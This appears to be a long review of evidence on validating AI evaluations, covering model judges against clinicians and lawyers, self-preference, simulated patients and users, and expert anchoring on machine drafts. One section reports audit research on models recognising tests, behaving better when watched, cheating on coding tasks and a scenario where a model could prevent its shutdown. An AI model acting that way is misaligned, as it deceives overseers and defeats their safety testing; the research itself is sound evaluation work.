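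Using several judges helped only if the rule for combining them was strict. When approval by two of the four was enough, the panel passed 16 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. Requiring all four to approve cut this to eight, about a quarter of the 31 replies that passed. Grok alone passed nine that the clinician rejected, so it achieved most of that improvement without a panel. A hospital could use disagreement between judges to choose messages for the nurse to read, but it shouldn't treat unanimous approval as enough to clear a reply.

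The sample is small, with 50 replies to 33 prompts. The deletions cut off 24 of the prompts in the middle of a word, and 14 of the 33 could still be answered without the missing text. These faults probably don't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between their average approval rate and the human majority's grew from 21 to 29 points when Afrasyab kept only clinical questions that had lost relevant information.

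Model judges can also be stricter than human raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, 10.8% of all answers satisfied the human raters but not the judge, and 0.9% satisfied only the judge. The judge had marked some accurate answers wrong because they lacked detail. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who were not lawyers but had the official answers and the relevant legal texts. A judge that compares an answer with a reference answer may penalise every difference, while one that must decide for itself whether a confident reply is justified may accept too many replies.

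### The same verdict for different reasons

A model judge and a clinician can both reject an answer for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* for incomplete answers, which leave out something a patient needs to stay safe. They tested three judge models with three kinds of instructions: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist for each question.

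When the model judge and the clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time, a difference that a study recording only verdicts would miss. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure condition, or explain when to seek help.

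The difference matters if the hospital uses the judge's comments to improve its data. Suppose the nurse rejects a reply to the jaw-pain message because it doesn't mention an ambulance, and the judge rejects it because it doesn't mention dental problems. If a model revises the reply based on the judge's comment, it will add advice about dentists and still not tell the woman to call an ambulance.

The judges' verdicts weren't very good either. DeLucia and colleagues measured them by AUC, which here is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

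Giving Llama 3.3 worked examples and telling it to look for omissions made it stricter, but no better at telling complete HealthBench answers from incomplete ones. It found 68% of the incomplete answers instead of 27%, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64.

The study's HealthBench results are less reliable than its MedExpert results. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4.1 was used to grade the answers against them, so the "clinician" verdict came partly from a model. For MedExpert, clinicians recorded the omissions in 540 answers themselves, and the judges' AUC never exceeded 0.56 on that dataset. The judges were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM. None of these was a leading model by 2026, so current judges may do better.

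### Comparisons in law and other professions

Model judges do better when experts have already written the grading criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and three model judges decided whether answers to 101 tasks met each item of a rubric. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini, so each of these models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat lower, at 0.535.

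Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, gave model judges a more open-ended question. A lawyer and two automatic methods each selected passages from the facts of ten human-rights cases, producing 30 sets. A different legal expert decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. Three open models answered the same questions. Their kappas with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

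The result is a reason not to rely on these judges, but the study is too small to rank them. All three models were several generations old by 2026. Only one expert assessed the passages, so it isn't clear whether a second lawyer would have agreed with the first more often than the models did.

A larger comparison gave better results. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed a model judge's assessments of generated appeal judgments in 50 cases. The model judge's agreement with the experts on the type of outcome had a kappa of 0.452. Its rank correlation with them was 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for the consistency of the facts. Reporting only the first correlation would hide how much less reliable the model judge was on the facts.

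A model judge that broadly agrees with experts can still pick a different winner. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) compares a model judge's ratings of four models on 50 questions with those of professional lawyers. The judge ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyers preferred OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, giving it an average score of 4.25 and Gemini 3.96. Both ranked Llama 3 last. With only 50 questions, there is stronger evidence about which model is worst than about which is best. A developer could use such a judge to eliminate weak candidates and then ask lawyers to choose among the rest.

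### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is the tendency of a model judge to favour its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigates the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training as possible sources. A judge may rate text like its own more highly, even if it can't identify the author.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. On difficult questions, a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses this second problem by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similar model's equally poor answer to the same question. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time and the other model's 25% of the time, the 25% would count as ordinary error and only the five-point difference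 as self-preference.

In Afrasyab's data, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also lenient towards other models. Adjusting for that leniency reduced the gap from 16 points to about 11, which could be chance with 50 prompts. Across all four models, the judges still tended to favour their own replies (p = 0.04).

Even a modest bias can change a ranking. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four. The other three judges put its rate at 30%, close to the highest.

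Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from the same family and models that behave like them. Models with similar training may also share gaps in knowledge. If neither the generator nor the judge has learned that jaw pain can signal a heart attack, the generator will leave it out and the judge won't flag the omission. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of their 49 health studies used only GPT-family judges.

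Recent models still show the problem. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65%. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models met the standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

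A model's preference for its own drafts could come from bias or from an inability to recognise better work. Either way, a developer who lets the model choose between its own draft and an expert-written example may leave the better one out of the training data.

### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

A judge can't match every expert if the experts disagree, so researchers often treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling. Li, Akhtar and colleagues give two examples from medicine. On HealthBench, agreement was measured with macro F1, which gives each type of label equal weight, and ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, a jury of models scored 0.47 against clinicians on a measure of how closely ratings match, while clinicians scored 0.43 against one another. A judge can exceed the agreement between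 experts because individual experts are inconsistent, so a consistent judge may agree with each of them more than they agree with one another.

Disagreement among experts doesn't always explain a judge's low agreement with them. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026), six medical experts marked open-ended answers with the official answer beside them. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.921 on a shared set of control items, while the judge's kappa with experts was only 0.649. The judge relied too much on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors in additional material. A hospital therefore has to measure how well its own nurses agree with each other on its own messages before it can attribute low agreement between the judge and the nurses to the difficulty of the task.

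A model judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily interchangeable with an expert. In Feng, Patel and colleagues' study, two specialists who saw the same pair of answers often disagreed, with weighted kappas of only 0.09 to 0.38, depending on the criterion. Yet their combined ratings clearly separated the best system from the worst, because individual differences tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out, so a judge that matched the specialists' level of agreement could still produce the wrong ranking if all its errors favoured one system.

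Expert panels also sometimes disagree with one another. Feng, Patel and colleagues note that in an earlier study, 12 physicians from one institution rated general-purpose tools above specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several criteria. Those physicians scored each answer separately against a rubric, and the questions came from ChatGPT users. Either difference could have changed the result.

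Averaging the experts' marks can also hide a minority view that is right. Suppose five clinicians read the message from the woman with the pillow. Four see a stiff jaw and choose Level 5, while the fifth, a cardiologist, chooses Level 1. The majority label is Level 5 and the average is 4.2. Scored against the majority label, a model judge that agrees with the cardiologist is marked wrong, while one that chooses Level 5 gets full marks.

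Something similar can go unnoticed in real data. Afrasyab's two independent clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies. The published agreement rates imply that Afrasyab sided with the stricter clinician on ten of these and the more lenient one on three. He was never outvoted, so the "consensus" was identical to his own marks. He treats it as a secondary reference and compares the judges with each independent clinician, which keeps the disagreement visible. Lasik and colleagues removed one expert as an outlier before they calculated the 0.921. That expert may have been careless, but removing the person who disagrees most makes the others look more unanimous.

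Discussion between raters doesn't necessarily solve this. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, warn that when several models discuss a case, pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority position. They point to related work that compares a diagnosis with several expert opinions instead of a single majority label. The hospital could similarly store every nurse's level and reason, and ask a cardiologist to review any message that even one nurse puts at Level 1. This would take more expert time, but only for messages where a mistake could be fatal.

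### Replacing the judge

Each of these agreement figures was measured on a particular version of a judge. Few studies have yet rerun a fixed test set with successive versions, and none of the 49 studies in Li, Akhtar and colleagues' review tested whether a judge's scores stay stable over time. The clearest measurements come from outside medicine and law. Sunkavalli's study of student essays and Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals both found that upgrading the judge can shift scores considerably.

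Zhang and Yang used frozen copies of open models, so they knew which version produced each mark. They also describe an earlier audit of four datasets in which judges chose between two answers. It compared successive releases of the MiniMax model, as well as Qwen3 models of different sizes, and found that a newer or larger judge wasn't interchangeable with the one it replaced.

A company can put a new model behind an old name, so a developer who uses a commercial model may not know that it has been replaced. Sunkavalli therefore had every judge re-score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. *QuantiBias* (2026) ran into this problem when it scored 150 answers with Gemini and Claude and scored them again a day later. Gemini had changed some of its labels although the researchers had changed nothing, while Claude repeated 95.3% of its main yes-or-no decisions. The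 researchers used one fixed version of Gemini for all later scoring and re-scored samples of the earlier answers so that the comparisons used marks from the same day.

Changing a judge's instructions can have the same effect as changing its model. *Who Drifted* tested its method for detecting a changed judge on several simulated changes, one of which kept the model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work. DeLucia and colleagues' Llama judge found 27% of incomplete answers with one prompt and 68% after the prompt was changed.

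None of the studies that replaced the judging model had clinicians or lawyers mark the same answers as the old and new judges. They show that scores change after an upgrade, but not whether the new judge agrees more with those experts. To find out, the hospital would have to keep the old judge available and have its nurses and both judges mark the same new replies. If the new judge approves more of them, the nurses' marks will show whether it has stopped rejecting good replies or started approving dangerous ones.

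## Comparisons of simulated users and patients with real people

The comparisons of model judges with experts used existing answers. A chatbot that talks to patients must also draw the right information from them, so testing it requires someone to play the patient. If the woman with the pillow mentions only her jaw, the test should show whether the chatbot asks about other symptoms.

### How a simulated user works

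τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), has the usual design. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works:

1. A model plays the customer. Its instructions contain a goal that the agent can't see, such as returning a delivered order, and often a persona, meaning facts and traits to act out.
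2. The customer and the agent take turns. The agent looks up and changes records in a database and has to follow the shop's rules.
3. A program then checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the required information.

In the hospital's version, the hidden instructions could include the woman's symptoms, her theory about the pillow, and a rule that she mentions feeling clammy only if asked. The program would check whether the chatbot assigned Level 1.

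*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used more elaborate simulated patients to test chatbots that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. Each simulated patient combined a real hospital record with an assigned personality, level of education, health literacy and memory for past illnesses. Another model checked every turn and corrected the patient when it fell out of character, but never corrected the chatbot. After the conversation, the researchers removed the diagnosis and treatment from the patient's instructions and asked it six questions, so that correct answers had to come from the chatbot's explanations. The best of eight chatbots scored 0.72 out of 1. However, the simulated patient could consult the whole conversation when it answered, which a real patient at home usually can't.

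Simulators replace actors, trials with real users, and scenarios that specialists script by hand. In medical schools, "simulated patient" normally means a trained actor. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes actors as highly realistic but expensive to recruit and train. It judges models against the actors' conversations because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain, and it acknowledges that this standard is imperfect.

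### Success rates with simulators and with people

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A hospital that upgraded its simulator could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its chatbot.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. These included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in the agent's five runs with a simulated customer. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%. The averages are close, but the simulator erred in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On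 tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of five failures in a row, so the tasks with five failures will include some that the agent can sometimes complete. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, because chance would more likely have moved the rate towards the agent's overall average of about 68%.

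Seshadri and colleagues measured how well the simulator stood in for each group by averaging the gap between simulated and human success rates over the six difficulty levels. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points for both African American and Indian speakers, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. With roughly 160 conversations per group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points, so the order of the countries is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the agent itself served African American speakers worse. It succeeded with 39.4% of them and 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers. This difference remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI, and a test with one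 simulated customer would have missed it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The table shows how GPT-4o, one of the general-purpose simulators, differed from people in the customer's role.

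| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

These counts are approximate because they come from matching words and patterns. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, and they complained less when something went wrong. The hospital's simulated patient might similarly report her age, jaw pain, clamminess and time of onset in one message. The chatbot would then never have to work out which question to ask, which is the hard part of the task.

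The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. After each conversation, people and models answered the same survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. τ-Bench's automatic check also differed from people's opinions. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may reject a valid alternative solution, but customers may miss a mistake in the database because they can't see it.

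Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and neither did four models trained specially for simulation or human-like behaviour. They also told GPT-5-mini how real customers had behaved. In a small trial on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

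In both of these studies, people acted out a goal they had been given. Customers with their own money at stake might differ from simulators even more. Two other comparisons let participants act more like themselves. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people with their own tastes and habits plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, recorded 40 people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus and built a simulated twin of each. The twins matched the real shoppers well on whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A simulator may therefore predict how many people will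 buy something without predicting what any one of them will buy.

### Tests with deliberately damaged simulators

Developers use several sets of measures to judge whether a simulator is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested these measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They had a simulator replay real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on websites, games and documents. They then planted a fault in the simulator, replayed each session, and checked whether the simulator's scores fell. A set of measures passed if at least one of its scores fell reliably.

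The ten faults in the simulated users included pursuing the wrong goal, switching language, giving up early and approving broken work. Measures from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six faults each, and those from VISTA detected five. The behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none, though they had built it for customer service, not this kind of work.

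All four missed favouritism, a test in which the simulated user excused one agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback, changing that agent's score and rank. Every message can look natural, because the bias is visible only when one compares how the user treats different agents. Such favouritism could also arise without anyone planting it, since models tend to prefer their own output.

Some scores were higher when simulated users behaved wrongly. VISTA's best measure for detecting simulated users who approved broken work rated the damaged sets of conversations above the sound ones about 99% of the time, probably because a user who accepts everything has few occasions to contradict its instructions.

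Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own set of measures, which caught all ten faults. But they designed it after seeing what the other measures missed, and it's less effective at sorting individual conversations. When the threshold was set to let through 5% of conversations in which the user's goal, requirements, manner, language or role had been altered, it kept only 10% of the good simulated ones. For favouritism, it did little better than guessing when a tenth of the conversations were damaged.

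A simulator that resembles people more closely may not be better at ranking agents. Researchers had six simulators rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The SimulatorArena simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched them on 26, although it scored higher on resemblance to real users. This evidence is limited, because the difference is only four pairs and a model classified the users' reactions. Still, a hospital choosing between two chatbots should check that its simulator ranks higher the one that real patients do better with, as well as that the simulator sounds like a patient.

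### Ratings by clinicians and teachers

Specialists who talk to simulated patients usually find them fairly believable. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. One rated them slightly realistic, four moderately realistic and one very realistic, and none reported a factual inconsistency. In the pilot study for *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians gave 20 ratings of the dialogue's realism, 19 of them positive. Both studies are small. Jang and colleagues had two emergency physicians talk to 48 of their simulated patients and judge whether each fitted its assigned personality, education, health literacy, memory and illness. Those judgments are narrower than ratings of realism, because a simulated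 patient can fit its description even if the description is unlike anyone who comes to the hospital.

Teachers seem harder to convince. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 15 trainee teachers each had five conversations with "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They said he was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart", which made it harder to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking. *StudentSim* (2026) cites an earlier study in which teachers also found simulated pupils too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat.

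In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a model the start of a real online maths lesson, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared that with what the real pupil wrote. Where the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2 to 3% of the time, and small Llama models trained on real pupils' messages did so 5 to 8% of the time. Nobody should expect 100%, because even the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. The trained models also came closer to real pupils in what they did and how they wrote. Three evaluators with experience of teaching or tutoring maths rated 190 turns, and their ratings also favoured training over prompting.

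### Patients who all resemble the average

A clinician who judges one conversation at a time can't tell whether the simulated patients differ enough from one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested whether they do with questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A model told to act moderately depressed tends to score 2 on all nine symptoms, while a real patient with the same total of 18 might score 3 on six and 0 on the rest.

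The study compared patients simulated by 17 models with real respondents who had the same questionnaire totals. Across the questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of the models' responses reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 62% of real responses. Students told to feign post-traumatic symptoms for money came closer than the models to how often genuinely injured students with the same totals answered "not at all". They gave that answer 0.90 times as often as the injured students, while no model playing an injured student exceeded 0.37 times.

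The paper explains the lack of variety with an inequality:

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σ H(each answer | persona)

Simulated patients' answers can vary only because their personas differ or because individual answers are random. A persona that names one of four severities adds at most 2 bits of information to the answers. The models also answered each question nearly the same way each time, so the nine answers to one persona had no more variety than a choice among 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers. The same calculation for real people with the same totals gives about 1,300 to 12,500.

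This uniformity can make a test uninformative. The researchers had an interviewing system identify each simulated patient's symptoms. When the patients were given only a severity level, they showed almost every symptom, so a system that always answered "present" would have done as well as one that used the patients' answers. When the patients were given real people's symptom profiles, 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The interviewing system then got 96 to 98% right, while always answering "present" would have got 81%.

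Simulated patients given only a severity level also had exaggerated symptoms. Models told to be mildly depressed had a median total score of 12, above the mild range's maximum of 9. The interviewing system placed 20 to 26% of patients given only a severity level in the intended range, compared with 42 to 61% of those with real profiles. Much of the system's apparent error therefore came from the simulated patients.

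Adding a life story to the persona helped little, but using real symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation found in those profiles. For the hospital, this suggests building simulated patients from varied past messages, including odd ones, instead of asking a model for "a patient with a possible heart attack". Such a request would probably produce chest pain, sweating and a painful left arm nearly every time, and rarely an unusual detail such as a pillow.

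### Scenarios that look like tests

A generated scenario can also fail because the model under test recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. This matters most in audits for bad behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates these audits. An auditor model plays the user and the software environment, and a judge scores the target model's behaviour.

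Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which was the test. The *realism win rate* is how often the judge chooses wrongly, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. On five cheating scenarios, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic audits.

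*Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* reports two problems with this measure. Judges find whichever transcript comes second more realistic, and win rates from Sonnet 4.5, the main judge in Kissane and colleagues' study, implied 28 to 45 points more realism than the same model's direct ratings. Kissane and colleagues' finding that real materials help is more credible than their exact figure of 32.8%, because two other measures also improved.

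Better materials don't make every scenario look real. When the target learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that were harmful or strange, so even a carefully written test of a dangerous situation may look like a test.

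In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Researchers also revised the scenarios by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together led to a median reduction of 47.3% in how often the target said it was being tested, but a target may notice without saying so. The more realistic scenarios also hid the temptation so well that some models never noticed it, and a model that misses an opportunity to misbehave hasn't shown that it would resist one. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes later work, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, that tripled the win rate.

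These methods show whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether real patients write like the simulated ones, which a triage nurse is better placed to judge.

### Which conclusions need people

Simulators have practical advantages that human trials lack. A developer can test last month's chatbot and this month's on the same simulated patient overnight, at little cost. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses safety, because a trainee or a system can make mistakes without harming anyone. It would be unethical, for example, to test an unfinished chatbot on a woman who is having a heart attack. A simulator can also be useful for training without being perfect. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) cites early randomised trials in which computer-based patients improved clinical reasoning about as much as actors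 did, though the gains depended heavily on the accompanying teaching.

Simulated patients are good at exposing a chatbot's faults. If the chatbot tells a polite, forthcoming simulated patient with obvious symptoms of serious illness to rest, and someone reads the conversation and confirms the failure, the hospital needs no further study to know that something is wrong. Success with such a patient is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will do well with a real patient who volunteers less or has less obvious symptoms. Simulators can also show whether an update has broken something that used to work, or eliminate clearly inferior chatbots, as long as the simulator stays fixed and treats every version alike.

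Researchers need to test a chatbot with real patients to learn how often it succeeds, whether it is better than a similar chatbot, whether people find it helpful, and whether it serves some groups worse than others. Agreement among several simulators isn't enough, because all of them may be too cooperative. Jang and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as a screening step before human evaluation.

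Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty level. If the hospital draws that set at random within each level, it can use the gap between simulated and human success to correct the overall result, just as it would correct a model judge's marks. But the correction applies only to people like those who took part. If the participants are all young, fluent writers of standard English, the corrected figure will still be wrong for the patients whom simulators imitate worst.

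## Experiments on experts who review machine drafts

Correcting a judge's marks and checking a simulator both depend on people who make up their own minds. In expert review, the specialist usually sees the model's answer first. The argument that review still keeps her judgement in the data goes like this:

1. Checking a draft is easier than writing one, so she can cover more examples.
2. When a draft is wrong, she notices.
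3. What she changes, and what she leaves alone, reflects her own judgement.
4. Review therefore preserves her influence on what the model learns.

The argument also assumes that she knows something the model doesn't. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with physicians.

### Where the time saving comes from

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. Writing took 52 seconds on average, editing 28 and giving instructions 46.

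Checking was faster than writing, but the doctors who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of the 144. They spent about 50 seconds on each of those, roughly as long as writing took. All the time saved came from the other 110 drafts, which took about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read a short answer, but perhaps not to think of what it leaves out.

Even so, other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the handwritten answers. Busy doctors write tersely, and one told a patient who asked about rest after surgery to resume daily activities, which the raters considered inaccurate and potentially harmful. But nobody rated the raw drafts separately, so the study doesn't show how much the doctors' editing contributed.

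It does show that a doctor may accept a draft that differs from what he would have written. One surgeon left in the advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two. He edited only where he strongly disagreed, and this was "not completely wrong". His choice was reasonable because he was approving a message to a patient and the advice was tolerable. But a developer who trained a model on that answer would be recording one week as a surgeon's opinion. The nurse might likewise accept Level 3 for a message that she would have put at Level 2.

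Review also seems better suited to removing things than to adding them. In direct editing, deletions outnumbered additions by 39 to 14. Omissions are harder to notice than errors because the reviewer has to think of what is missing. To notice that a reply about jaw pain doesn't mention an ambulance, the nurse has to work out what the reply should contain, which is most of the work of writing it. Another possible explanation is that the drafts were complete but wordy.

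### How far a suggestion moves a label

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of anchoring among experts. Four specialists in international policy analysed interviews about AI policy in India, starting by listing the topics covered. The two who worked alone produced a combined list of 27 topics, while the two who saw GPT-4's suggestions settled on 12, mostly by merging or deleting what the model had proposed. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these were missing from the model's list, including policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the specialists insisted on keeping.

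In the second stage, each specialist assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with the model's labels shown and one without. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them, and it was higher with suggestions on every interview. The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

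Choi, Akter and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. That is probably part of the explanation, but a person keeping track of 20 topics will overlook some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. The study can't separate the two effects because there was no answer key. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since there were only four specialists and four interviews. The suggestions clearly affected the model's measured performance, because 44% of its labels were right when judged against the unaided specialists, compared with 71% when judged against specialists who had seen those labels.

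A larger, preregistered experiment found the same inflation, but with crowdworkers rather than experts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people make more than 7,000 annotations of conversations about vaccination and city life. Seeing suggested labels didn't save workers time. On the main dataset, they took 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people labelling each item chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. That rose to between 81 and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, and GPT-4's measured F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

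The shift also changed the apparent findings. Unaided workers found 4 passages out of 200 in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's labels found 19. Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might resist suggestions more, but the policy study is too small to show whether they do.

For numerical judgements, researchers can measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

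weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate in view. If an expert first estimates 40%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has given the model's advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the machine's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one.

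Giving weight to the model's answer can be rational. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them is best, and the experts' accuracy did improve overall. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to know what the expert thinks, because with a weight of 0.5, a correction moves the label only half as far from the model's answer as the expert's own judgement would.

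Anchoring can also undermine the use of a small expert sample to correct a model judge. In the earlier example, the nurse disagreed with the judge on 30 answers, and the corrected pass rate was 81%, give or take 5.2 points. If she had seen the judge's verdicts first and adopted them on half of those answers, the corrected rate would have been 86.5%, give or take 3.8 points. That estimate would have been further from her real opinion but would have appeared more precise.

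### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Moving an expert's label towards the model's answer does little harm when the model is right. Researchers have to give experts faulty advice on purpose to find out whether they notice when the model is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study with the largest effect, a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

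| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they trust, not how often a real product would mislead them.

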